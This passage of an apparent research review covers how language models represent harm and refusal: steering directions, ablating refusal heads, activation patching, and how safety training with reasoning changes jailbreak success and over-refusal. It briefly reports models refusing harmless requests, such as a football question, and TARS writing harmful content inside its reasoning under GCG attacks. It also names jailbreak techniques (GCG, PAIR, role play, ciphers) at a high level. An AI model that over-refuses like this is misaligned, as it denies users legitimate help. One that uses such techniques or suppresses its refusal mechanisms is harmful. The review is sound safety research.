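To validate the recognition axis, the researchers steered three instruction-tuned models by adding it while the models answered 100 ambiguous prompts. One prompt asked about an effective way to silence someone, and without steering, Llama-3.1-8B suggested a calm and firm tone. Steering raised the share of answers based on a harmful reading of the prompt from 8% to 96% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 27% to 74% in Mistral-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share reached 42%.

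Llama refused in fewer than 10% of the cases where it had read a harmful meaning into the prompt, and in the rest it wrote dark content with a warning. Mistral and Qwen refused in more than 93% of such cases. Only Llama's behavior fits the study's title. In the other two models, adding harm still led to refusal, which would be expected whether refusal depends on a separate harm signal or there is only one signal.

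Wu and colleagues then switched off the refusal heads and added the recognition axis at increasing strengths. The text became more toxic and the refusal rate stayed at zero. The design partly determined this result, since those heads are responsible for refusal. But the result does show that even a very strong harm signal doesn't easily cause refusal without them.

In the reverse test, adding the execution axis to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca set raised refusals from zero to 96% in Llama, 42% in Mistral and 18% in Qwen. On a second set of harmless prompts, the figures were 64%, 6% and 28%. Adding the axis is almost enough by itself to make Llama refuse, but the axis captures only part of what makes Mistral and Qwen refuse.

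Wu and colleagues also compared the two axes at every layer. In early layers the axes pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.9. In deep layers their cosine was close to that of random pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues describe the early pattern as a reflex in which recognising harm immediately suppresses the model's answer, and say the two signals then separate.

The early result may owe something to the way they built the axes. Rearranging the terms of the second formula gives

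execution ≈ [harmful(on) − harmless(on)] − [harmful(off) − harmless(off)]

and the last bracket is the recognition axis with a minus sign. Suppose that in an early layer the heads do nothing except shrink the difference between harmful and harmless prompts by a tenth. The execution axis is then −0.1 times the recognition axis, and their cosine is −1, though no refusal has taken place. The deep layers are more informative. A cosine near zero there means that the heads add something to harmful prompts that lies at right angles to the harm difference.

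*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, and did not find the harm and refusal directions opposed in the early layers. The model detected harm in its middle layers. The change in the residual stream that accompanied refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine between -0.10 and 0.10. The length of that change grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, though residual vectors tend to grow with depth anyway. The two studies' results differ for the early layers, but in both, harm and refusal are separate in the late ones.

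### One refusal direction or many

The steering experiments above treat refusal as a single direction, as Arditi and colleagues did. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions with gradient-based optimisation instead of subtracting averages, and found several that work independently. They describe refusal with *concept cones*. A cone contains every combination

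r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which the b's are basic refusal directions and none of the weights λ is negative. Any direction inside the cone can control refusal, so the one that researchers get from subtracting averages is one choice among many.

Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that two directions at right angles can still interact. Later layers are nonlinear, so a push along one direction may change how the model uses the other. They therefore propose a stricter condition, *representational independence*, that covers these nonlinear effects. By this standard, a cosine of 0.1 between harm and refusal is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, so Zhao and colleagues' argument depends on the inversion test.

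Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as when a request is incomplete, asks for something the model cannot do, or treats the model as a person. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between directions for different categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and sometimes near zero. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had a similarity of 0.95 or more, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories.

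The cosines between categories may even exaggerate how much the directions share. Ten of the 11 directions subtract an average taken from the same pool of harmless prompts. Write a₁ and a₂ for the averages of two refusal categories and b for the harmless average, measured from a common centre. If all three are equally long and at right angles to one another, then

(a₁ − b) · (a₂ − b) = |b|²

and each difference has length √2 |b|, so their cosine is ½. Two categories of refusal with nothing in common would still score 0.5.

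Yet steering along any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which the unsteered models refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma, every direction raised both rates to at least 92%, though rates this high leave little room for differences. One clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B, which left the rates at 50% and 47%. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the responses they produced. For example, the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the one from requests for help with crimes produced moral objections.

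Removing directions gave less uniform results. In Gemma, removing any single category's direction turned at most about 14% of refusals of harmful prompts into answers, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 81%. Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, which break a vector down into a small number of active features, and found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to a topic or style. This partly reconciles the two views, since refusal has many directions, but they overlap enough that pushing along one of them affects refusal in general.

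Another comparison in the same study raises a problem for the usual way of finding a refusal direction. Joad and colleagues computed the average activations for harmful prompts that Gemma refused and for harmless prompts that it refused by mistake, then subtracted the average for accepted harmless prompts from each. Gemma refused both groups, so the two directions should be similar at a position that encoded only refusal, but their cosine similarity was about 0.10.

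A little geometry shows how far this is from what Zhao and colleagues found at the template's last token. Let p be the first average minus the accepted one and q the second minus the accepted one, with an angle θ between them. The wrongly refused prompts lie closer to the refused harmful cluster only if

|q| cos θ > |p|/2

With a cosine of 0.10, q would have to be more than five times as long as p, so the prompts that Gemma wrongly refused probably lay closer to the harmless requests that it accepted. The conflict is hard to interpret because Joad and colleagues studied a different model and read the second-to-last token of the template, and the direction for wrongly refused prompts was less stable than the others. But when they held harm constant by subtracting accepted harmful prompts from refused ones, the resulting direction had a cosine of only 0.47 with the usual refusal direction.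 The usual direction may therefore encode a good deal of information about harm.

### Comparing directions between models

Studies of safety training often extract a refusal direction before and after training and report the cosine between the two. Joad and colleagues found a cosine of 0.5 between the directions for two categories of refusal in a single unchanged model. The cosine between directions before and after training can therefore fall to 0.5 without any new mechanism if training changes which requests a model refuses, or on what grounds.

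Cones lead to the same difficulty. Two models could have an identical cone with perpendicular basic directions b₁ and b₂, but the averages could give 0.90b₁ + 0.44b₂ in one model and 0.44b₁ + 0.90b₂ in the other. The cosine between these two directions would be 0.79, even though everything that controls refusal was the same in both models. To find out whether a low cosine matters, researchers need to steer each model with the other's direction, as Du and colleagues did.

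Chance also produces larger cosines at some tokens than at others. For two unrelated directions in a space of n dimensions, the typical size of the cosine is about

1/√n

which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. But Reblitz-Richardson found that near the end of the template, the vectors of four models really varied along only about 8 to 15 dimensions. With 15 dimensions the typical value is 0.26. In the three models where Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions for refusal and moral judgment, unrelated directions exceeded 0.41 to 0.51 in one case out of 20. A cosine of 0.3 between two directions at this position is therefore no sign that they are related. A careful comparison gives the chance value for the token as well as the cosine between two samples from the same model, which sets a realistic upper limit.

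In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, the measured similarity between the harm and refusal directions depends heavily on the token position where they are read. Reblitz-Richardson measured a d′ of 5.01 for harm at the request's last token, and a cosine of 0.16 between that harm direction and a refusal direction read at a later position. When both directions were read at the request's last token, the cosine was 0.977 on standardised vectors, because the two sets of prompts used to compute them largely overlap there. The lower cosine suggests that a model trained to reason about safety can also represent harm and refusal separately. There is no baseline from before that training, so it is unclear whether deliberative alignment contributed to the d′.

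## Supervised training with and without safety reasoning

Nobody has published a perfectly matched pair of models trained with and without safety reasoning, but Nguyen and colleagues came close. They trained three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, then compared how the versions behave and how they compute a refusal.

### Three versions of each model

The *plain version* learned to reproduce example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. The *reasoning version* learned to reproduce the same kind of answers, each with reasoning before it. The *ORPO version* learned from pairs of answers without reasoning. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) trains a model to make the better answer in each pair more likely than the worse one.

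The plain and reasoning versions used the same 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were ordinary instructions from Alpaca and 4,000 came from BeaverTails, a collection of safety-related questions and answers. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) had already added reasoning to these examples in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*. They showed GPT-4o each question and its answer, and asked for first-person steps leading from one to the other. For a harmful question, GPT-4o had to explain what was harmful and why a model should reject it. For a harmless one, it had to explain why the question was safe and then work towards the answer.

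The reasoning justifies a decision that GPT-4o had already seen. In deliberative alignment, by contrast, a model reasons from a written policy, and a reward model discards poor attempts. Nguyen and colleagues' results apply most directly to the simpler method of imitating written justifications.

Nguyen and colleagues updated all of each model's weights for three passes through the data and kept the training settings the same across versions. However, ORPO requires a rejected answer for every prompt, so they built a different training set for it from 11,179 BeaverTails prompts, and any difference between ORPO and the other versions may come from the data. Qwen3-8B, which they describe as a reasoning model, refused 17% of harmless test prompts before they trained it, compared with 6% for Llama and 0.4% for Gemma. It had probably already had some safety training, so Llama and Gemma are the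 better tests.

### Behaviour after training

The evaluation used three test sets. WildJailbreak supplied 2,000 disguised harmful requests. StrongREJECT supplied 420 harmful prompts, some direct and others using six kinds of attack, such as role play or a cipher. XSTest supplied 250 safe prompts to measure over-refusal.

| Model and version | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | StrongREJECT attacks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
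|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, plain | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, untrained | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, plain | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, untrained | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, plain | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
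| Qwen, reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

In Llama and Gemma, adding reasoning greatly reduced both successful StrongREJECT attacks and refusals of harmless prompts, so the models became more selective, not just more cautious. This could reflect a sharper internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. But the reasoning versions can also write about a request before answering, and that extra text alone might explain the better decisions.

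The results on WildJailbreak are less favourable. Reasoning clearly helped only Gemma, while for Llama and Qwen the confidence intervals of the plain and reasoning versions overlap. One prompt asked Llama to play a social media influencer and hint, in coded language, that a public figure had joined the January 6 crowd. The reasoning version failed to recognise the harm. It reasoned that creative and persuasive content is not harmful, judged the request safe and wrote the posts.

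Nguyen and colleagues used a single random seed, so small differences in the table may not reappear in a second training run. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on harmless data with three seeds each, compliance with harmful requests differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

### Differences in the refusal direction

Nguyen and colleagues next used 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts to compute a refusal direction at every layer of every version, and compared the directions by cosine similarity.

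In all three model families, training moved the direction away from the base model's, and the plain and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than to the reasoning direction. In Gemma, the three directions partly converged between layers 13 and 21, and the cosine between the plain and ORPO directions then fell only from 0.8 to 0.72. In Qwen, the plain and ORPO directions converged in the middle layers, but the reasoning direction stayed apart. The directions converged least in Llama.

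The choice of prompts does not explain these differences. When Nguyen and colleagues recomputed the directions from random samples of the prompts, the cosine similarity between the new and original directions stayed above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, where it was 0.7 to 0.8. They conclude that training on reasoning creates a qualitatively different pathway to refusal.

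They also measured the length of the direction, divided by the average length of the vectors at that layer:

m = |mean harmful − mean harmless| / average vector length

In the plain and ORPO versions of Llama, m peaked in layers 22 to 27 of 32 and then declined. In the same versions of Qwen, it peaked in layers 22 to 30 of 36. In the reasoning versions of both models, m rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. Gemma fit this pattern less well. In its ORPO version, m was highest in the late layers, and in its reasoning version, m was high at layers 24 to 26 and again at layers 36 and 37.

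Nguyen and colleagues take the gradual rise as a sign that reasoning spreads refusal across the network. We cannot tell from m whether the distinction between harmful and harmless requests also weakened, because m ignores how much the vectors vary within each group. Suppose that the average vector length is 100 in two models. In one, the group means are 20 apart and the spread along that line is 5, so m is 0.20 and d′ is 4. In the other, the means are 15 apart and the spread is 2.5, so m is lower, at 0.15, but the distinction is sharper, with a d′ of 6. Nguyen and colleagues do not report the spread, so we cannot tell from their measurements whether safety reasoning changed d′.

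### The next token as an alternative explanation

Joad and colleagues' results suggest that such a direction may carry information about harm as well as refusal. Near the end of the prompt, it also reflects what the model is about to write. A plain version is about to write "I cannot" after a harmful prompt and something else after a harmless one, while a reasoning version may start both replies the same way. In the published examples from Gemma, the replies to a request for bomb instructions and to a question about where to buy a can of Coke both open with the marker that starts the reasoning, followed by "The question", and give the verdict later.

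This difference alone could rotate the refusal direction. Let h be the part of the direction that tracks the content of the request, and f the part that tracks the difference between the two opening words. Then

plain direction = h + f

reasoning direction ≈ h

If h and f are at right angles, the cosine between the two directions is

|h| / √(|h|² + |f|²)

This is 0.71 when the parts are equally long and 0.45 when f is twice as long as h, even though h is the same in both models. The ORPO version also starts harmful replies with a refusal, so its direction would contain a similar f and resemble the plain version's. If f is strongest in the layers where a refusal forms, the plain and ORPO versions would also have a peak in m that the reasoning version lacks. The format of the reply could therefore explain two findings that look like a new mechanism. This explanation is an inference from the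 training format, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test it. They also do not state which token they read, and the explanation is most plausible for the template's last token.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) showed how much the reply format can matter without any change to a model's weights. The study used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received each question twice, once with the answer options and an instruction to reply with a single letter, and once without the options, so that it could answer freely.

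Epifantsev and colleagues looked at the questions that Llama refused in at least six of ten free-form attempts. At layer 11, the vectors for the free-form versions had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The multiple-choice versions were about equally hazardous subjects, but their cosine was only 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

The answer options also add text to the prompt, so Epifantsev and colleagues separately tested the instruction to answer with a letter. When the prompt included the options but not this instruction, the probability that Llama would open with "I", its usual first word in a refusal, was about 0.5. Adding the instruction reduced it to about 0.05. Telling Llama only that the question was multiple choice had much less effect. They did not measure the harm signal, which the instruction may also have changed. In Qwen3-8B, the cosines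 were near zero in both formats, so the evidence for the geometric result comes mainly from Llama.

Cao and colleagues provide a second piece of evidence from a reasoning model that had almost stopped reasoning after fine-tuning. A frozen probe separated the prompts as well as before at the request's last token, but less well at the template's last token. A change in whether a model starts by reasoning can therefore coincide with a change in the probe's performance at the end of the template but not at the end of the request.

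Another problem with the Qwen comparison is that Nguyen and colleagues switched the model's thinking mode on for the reasoning version and off for the other two. Switching it off inserts an empty reasoning block at the start of the assistant's turn, as the prompts in Epifantsev and colleagues' study show. If Nguyen and colleagues kept these settings when they computed the directions, the versions had different text just before their answers.

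Llama's results are the hardest to explain by format. Its reasoning version often skipped the visible reasoning, especially on direct harmful requests like those used to compute the direction. When asked for instructions on insider trading, it began with "I cannot provide instructions", much as a plain version would. Its direction still differed from the plain version's. Either training on reasoning changed something beyond the opening words, or the model skipped the reasoning too inconsistently to remove the effect of format. Comparing the two versions only on prompts where both open with the same words would help distinguish these explanations.

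### Which components cause the refusal

To find out which parts of a model are responsible for refusal, Nguyen and colleagues used *activation patching*. They ran a harmful prompt but replaced the vector at one layer with the vector from a harmless prompt. They then measured how far this moved the model from refusal towards compliance, using L, the gap between its scores (logits) for the likeliest refusal token and the likeliest compliance token:

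effect = [L(patched) − L(harmful)] / [L(harmless) − L(harmful)]

An effect of 1 means the patch fully produced the behaviour of the harmless prompt, and 0 means it did nothing. In every version, the largest effects were in late layers. Nguyen and colleagues then patched individual attention heads and MLPs in the five most influential layers. Components with a positive effect promote refusal, and those with a negative effect work against it.

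In the plain version of Llama, the most influential component was an attention head in layer 30, with an effect of −0.33. This weakened to −0.20 in the reasoning version and −0.15 under ORPO. In the reasoning version, the MLP in layer 31 had by far the largest effect, +0.90. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that learning from reasoning shifted causal influence from attention heads to MLPs.

The other two families support this only in part. In Gemma's plain and ORPO versions, all the patched components had similar positive effects, between 0.24 and 0.47. In its reasoning version, the effects were less even, and MLPs mattered more than attention heads. But the strongest component, the MLP in layer 39, had an effect of −0.44, so it worked against refusal. Qwen relied mainly on MLPs in all three versions, and the strongest one in its reasoning version also worked against refusal, at −0.36. MLPs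 dominate in the reasoning versions of all three families, but their effects on refusal differ.

Resampling the prompts left the ranking of components in the reasoning versions of Llama and Gemma fairly stable, with average rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.93, so the patterns are not just an effect of a few unusual prompts. What the patterns mean is less certain. L compares refusal tokens with compliance tokens, which suits a model that refuses at once, but in a model that reasons first, both kinds of token may be unlikely at the start of the reply. Nguyen and colleagues removed the reasoning blocks from Gemma's and Qwen's replies to sort them into refusals and compliance, but they do not explain where in the reply they measured L.

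The location of the effects also limits what they reveal about how the model represents harm. Llama's influential MLP is at the very end of the network, where the next token is determined. A change there is better explained by a different output step, or a different link from harm to refusal, than by a sharper reading of the request. But the design favours late components, since Nguyen and colleagues examined individual parts only in the five layers with the largest effects. They would have missed a change in how earlier layers represent harm.

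### Steering at earlier and later layers

Nguyen and colleagues borrow the terms recognition and execution from Wu and colleagues but define them differently. Their *recognition layers* are the five with the highest m, and their *execution layers* are the five where patching had the largest effect. At each set of layers, they pushed models towards refusal and tested them on 250 WildJailbreak prompts.

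| Version and layers steered | Attack success without a push | Attack success at strength 20 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma plain, recognition | 43.2% | 35.2% | −8.0 |
| Gemma plain, execution | 43.2% | 39.6% | −3.6 |
| Gemma reasoning, recognition | 36.0% | 17.2% | −18.8 |
| Gemma reasoning, execution | 38.0% | 32.8% | −5.2 |
| Qwen plain, recognition | 32.8% | 5.6% | −27.2 |
| Qwen plain, execution | 31.2% | 20.4% | −10.8 |
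| Qwen reasoning, shared layers | 32.4% | 30.8% | −1.6 |

These changes come from the detailed results. The main text gives slightly different figures for some, such as 5.8 points instead of 5.2 for the reasoning version of Gemma at its execution layers.

In Gemma, steering at the recognition layers had more than twice as much effect on the reasoning version as on the plain one, and accuracy on general knowledge questions hardly changed. This suggests a stronger link from harm to refusal but doesn't establish one, because Nguyen and colleagues steered each version along its own direction and at different layers (22 to 26 in the reasoning version, 27 to 31 in the plain one). The directions also mix harm with refusal. Testing the link would require applying the same harm direction at the same layer and strength in both versions.

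The method may also explain part of the advantage of recognition layers over execution layers. Nguyen and colleagues steered with what they call the normalised refusal direction. If they normalised it by dividing by the average vector length, its length is m. They chose the recognition layers because m is largest there, so in that case the same setting would have steered the model more strongly at those layers than at the execution layers.

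Safety reasoning did not make every model easier to steer. In Qwen's reasoning version, the recognition and execution layers coincided near the end of the network, and steering had almost no effect. Steering strongly affected Qwen's plain version, but at strength 20 it also cut accuracy on general knowledge questions from 59% to 30%. All of these figures come from single runs, and the starting rates in Gemma's reasoning version differed by two points before any steering, so small effects may be noise.

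### Varying safety data and reasoning separately

Nguyen and colleagues trained every version on safety examples, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of reasoning about safety from that of reasoning in general. Hu and colleagues trained models with and without safety examples and with and without reasoning. They measured the average attack success rate on SorryBench, which contains harmful requests from 44 categories and versions of those requests rewritten in 20 ways, including slang, persuasion, ciphers and other languages.

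| Base model | Neither | Safety examples only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 39.7% | 26.0% | 28.5% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0% | 11.3% | 24.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.6% | 9.2% | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.0% | 30.2% | 25.2% | 6.6% |

Training on reasoning reduced successful attacks even without safety examples, and combining the two worked best in all four models. The gain from adding reasoning to safety examples ranged from under 4 points in the two newer Llama models to almost 24 in Mistral.

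The "reasoning only" condition may include safety reasoning. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o write reasoning for harmless questions, they asked it to explain why each question was safe. If they used the same instructions for this condition, the models learned to consider safety without seeing a harmful request. That would make them a poor control for general reasoning, but it would also make their lower attack success rates more interesting. Hu and colleagues did not examine the models' internal representations. Measuring d′ in all four conditions would show much better than behaviour alone whether reasoning, safety examples or the combination sharpens the models' distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

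Hu and colleagues tested whether safety depends on writing the reasoning out. They took the 3B model after it had received further preference training and gave it prompts designed to make it skip its reasoning. Average attack success rose only from 0.6% to 0.8%. If the safety training had only taught the model to reason before answering, skipping the reasoning should have raised attack success more, so the model's weights must also support refusal in some other way. But the preference training had already cut attack success from 7.6% to 0.6%, so the safety that remains when the model skips its reasoning may come from that stage and not from learning to reason. They also do not report how often the prompts prevented the reasoning.

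The reasoning and the answer can also disagree. In about 15% of the failures Hu and colleagues examined, sound reasoning preceded an unsafe answer, or faulty reasoning preceded a safe one. Their method therefore scores the two parts separately and puts more of the training on whichever is more harmful. These cases suggest that a model that correctly describes a harm in its reasoning may still give an unsafe answer.

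### Refusal without the heads used for reasoning

Before training any models, Hu and colleagues tested whether refusal in ordinary chat models depends on reasoning. They fitted two probes to each attention head, one to separate harmful from harmless questions and one to separate correct from incorrect answers to commonsense questions. In Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the harm probes were almost perfect in every layer. The probes for correct answers stayed near chance for the first 11 layers and later rose to just over 60% accuracy.

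The researchers then switched off the 10% of heads in the first 11 layers that had scored highest on the commonsense task.

| Chat model | Commonsense accuracy, before and after | Safe responses, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.4%, 23.8% | 100.0%, 99.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.7%, 33.4% | 99.6%, 100.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.3%, 32.8% | 97.0%, 98.2% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that conventional safety training produces superficial refusals that do not rely on reasoning. Their experiment shows that these models can lose much of their commonsense accuracy without becoming unsafe on direct harmful requests. It is weaker evidence about what those heads do. They ranked the heads in layers where the probes were near chance, so the ranking may be mostly noise. They also report no comparison with random heads, and damage to any early heads might affect a hard task before an easy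 one. Finally, they judged the safety of responses with Llama Guard, which could rate harmless nonsense as safe.

Hu and colleagues switched off the heads used for reasoning only in existing chat models, so even a perfect version of this experiment would apply only to ordinary refusal training. If safety reasoning makes refusal depend on those heads, switching them off should weaken refusal in a model trained on safety reasoning but not in a matching model trained without it. Hu and colleagues had both kinds of model but did not run the test on them.

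### What the models represent before they reply

A prompt-only probe avoids the problem of reply format better than a refusal direction does, as long as researchers apply the probe before the template. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* includes a small, similar experiment, although it reads the last token of the input. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. One version learned fixed refusals, and another learned answers written for each harmful request, which explained why the request was harmful and often redirected the user. These explanations are close to safety reasoning, but the model gives them as its final answer rather than in a chain of thought before it.

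Training on fixed refusals may change a model differently from training on tailored responses. The researchers found that a model learns a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, reproducing either almost perfectly after about 100 training steps. It can do so without learning why a request is harmful. They also compared the gradients, the changes that each target would make to the output layer, on the same four harmful prompts. The gradient for a fixed refusal was eight times as large as that for a tailored response, and the two were nearly at right angles (a cosine of −0.05). The targets therefore change the output layer in different directions from the start, but this measurement does not cover the layers that represent the request.

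The researchers fitted a new probe to each version, using 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from Alpaca. Accuracy was about 99.7% at the early, middle and final layers they report, in the base model and both trained versions. Behaviour changed far more, as Llama Guard rated 92.5% of the base model's responses to AdvBench as unsafe, compared with 44.6% after training on fixed refusals and 35.6% after training on tailored explanations.

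The contrast shows that safety can improve greatly without a large change in a probe's accuracy. The representation of harm may still have changed, because accuracy this close to its maximum, like AUROC, can stay almost the same when d′ changes. With normally distributed scores and a threshold halfway between the groups, accuracy is Φ(d′/2), so 99.7% corresponds to a d′ of about 5.5, or roughly two errors in 600 prompts. Raising d′ to 7 would remove only about two errors. Accuracy may also be inflated because the two prompt sets came from different sources.

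Nguyen and colleagues have made public the nine models they trained, which would allow a better test. Researchers could fit a new probe to the plain and reasoning versions of Llama and Gemma at the request's last token, using prompts that differ in harm but barely in wording. If d′ were higher in the reasoning versions across several training seeds, that would be direct evidence that learning to reason about safety sharpens the distinction between harmful and harmless requests before the model starts its response.

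## Reinforcement learning and distillation of safety reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own reasoning instead of copying another model's. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained a small model this way and reported that it separates harmful from harmless prompts better, even before it writes any reasoning. This is the strongest explicit claim so far that safety reasoning sharpens a model's representations. Unlike most other studies, this one also includes a control model trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning but without reasoning.

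### How TARS trains a model

The method, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), starts from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model that does not reason before it answers. Kim and colleagues first gave this model a short round of supervised training on about 3,600 examples. DeepSeek-R1 had written four chains of thought and answers for each of 1,000 harmful prompts, and the researchers removed those with empty reasoning. Some of the remaining examples were unsafe, but they only had to teach the model what reasoning looks like. The researchers kept the training light so that the model's responses would stay varied. When they trained longer and at a higher learning rate, the model explored less during reinforcement learning and had a worse balance between safety and over-refusal.

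The reinforcement stage used 2,000 prompts, a mixture of harmful requests, ordinary requests and harmless requests that look harmful. In earlier runs with only harmful prompts, the model's reasoning became shorter and it began to refuse almost anything. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, one model trained this way refused, citing the risk of players injuring each other. A model trained on the full mixture answered the question.

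The two kinds of prompt have separate rewards. For a harmful prompt, let s be the highest score that OpenAI's moderation tool gives the answer in any category of harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The safety reward is

r = 1 if s < 0.1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

For a harmless prompt, a general reward model judges how well the answer does what the user asked, and its score g becomes a number between 0 and 1:

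r = σ(g)

where σ is the logistic function. In both cases, the total reward is r multiplied by a format score, which is 1 if the markers around the reasoning are present and in order and 0 if they are not. An answer to a harmful prompt with s = 0.3 therefore earns 0.7, or nothing if the model never closed its reasoning.

The training algorithm, GRPO, generates eight responses to each prompt and compares their rewards:

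advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

It then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. This helps to explain why training on harmful prompts alone failed. Once all eight responses are refusals with a reward of 1, there is no difference in reward to learn from, so the training does not favour careful reasoning over reflexive refusal.

As in the reinforcement stage of deliberative alignment, the reward is not based on the content of the chain of thought, and any sharper distinction between prompts would be a side effect.

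### The same training without reasoning

Kim and colleagues compared TARS with three other ways of training the same Qwen model. The first continued supervised training on eight R1 responses per prompt. The second used DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The third used reinforcement learning on answers alone, with no reasoning in either the initial supervised stage or the reinforcement stage. They tested each method on five training mixtures, ranging from 10% to 90% harmful prompts, and matched the amount of computation.

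The answer-only version is a good control for the effect of reasoning because it shares TARS's original model, prompts and rewards. But comparing the two cannot separate the effect of reasoning about safety from that of reasoning in general, because no version learned to reason only about other topics.

The evaluation used 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, each under four kinds of attack, and the harmless prompts in XSTest. TARS had the best trade-off between blocking attacks and answering harmless prompts. Reinforcement learning without reasoning did better than supervised training with reasoning, so reinforcement learning accounts for a good part of the gain. Kim and colleagues also tried other supervised settings, including choosing the best R1 responses by reward, but none blocked many more attacks.

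Two of the attacks, GCG and PAIR, affect reasoning models differently. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. PAIR has another language model repeatedly rewrite the request in ordinary language.

| Attack and training | Responses in which the model closed its reasoning | Attacks blocked in those responses |
|---|---|---|
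| GCG, TARS | 68.7% | 92.8% |
| GCG, supervised | 91.9% | 82.7% |
| PAIR, TARS | 99.9% | 94.5% |
| PAIR, supervised | 94.8% | 73.0% |

GCG attacks disrupted the format of TARS's responses far more often than PAIR attacks did. In one pattern, TARS wrote a harmful answer where its reasoning should have been, closed the reasoning, and then gave a safe answer. TARS therefore has some protection that does not depend on sound reasoning. That protection could equally come from how it represents the request or from how it starts a final answer.

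*Beyond SFT* (2025) also compares reinforcement learning with supervised training, this time in a distilled R1 model with 7 billion parameters. It measures entropy at words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often mark a change of mind. Entropy is low when a model is nearly certain of its next token. On unsafe prompts, the average was 0.24 in the original model, 0.12 after supervised training and 0.09 after reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training made the model more certain at these words, and supervised training was enough to produce most of the change. Either a clearer representation of harm or a firmer habit of refusing could explain the lower entropy.

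### The claim about prompts

To find out why TARS worked, Kim and colleagues looked at how each model represents a prompt before it starts to reason. Using the version of each model trained on equal parts harmful and harmless prompts, they collected final-layer vectors for harmful prompts with GCG attacks and safe prompts from XSTest. They reduced these vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, then fitted a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with the straight boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The width of that gap is the *margin*.

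TARS had the widest margin of the four methods. Kim and colleagues point out that reasoning is the only difference between TARS and the answer-only version, yet the TARS model already separated the prompts better before it began reasoning. They hypothesize that training a model to reason more helpfully updates all its parameters, including those that process the prompt.

The logic is sound, since a real difference before the reasoning starts must come from training. Much is also plausibly settled early. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* reports that reasoning beyond the first fifth of a chain of thought rarely changes a model's final decision. But it is unclear whether the margin measures the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

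### What a margin on a UMAP map measures

UMAP finds each point's nearest neighbours in the full space and arranges the points on a plane so that neighbours stay close. It is good at showing that groups exist, but when two groups have no neighbours in common, the gap between them on the map depends heavily on the layout's settings and starting positions. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that the positions and sizes of clusters on such maps need not match the original data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites Chari and Pachter, who found that UMAP and the related method t-SNE often misrepresented both which points were neighbours and the shape of the clusters in genetic data from single cells.

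*Statistical power for cluster analysis* (2020) tested UMAP on simulated datasets of 1,000 observations with 15 features, where the distance between the groups was known in advance. UMAP generally shrank distances below about 3 and enlarged those above about 4, sometimes dramatically. If it did the same here, a modest difference between TARS and the answer-only model could look like a large one. This distortion alone would not reverse the order of the two models, so the map is still weak evidence that TARS separates the two groups of prompts more than the answer-only model does.

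The margin adds problems of its own. Kim and colleagues used a soft-margin classifier, which tolerates some points on the wrong side. It chooses a weight vector w and an offset b to minimise

½|w|² + C × (sum of violations)

where C, set to 1, determines how much each violation costs. The margin is

2/|w|

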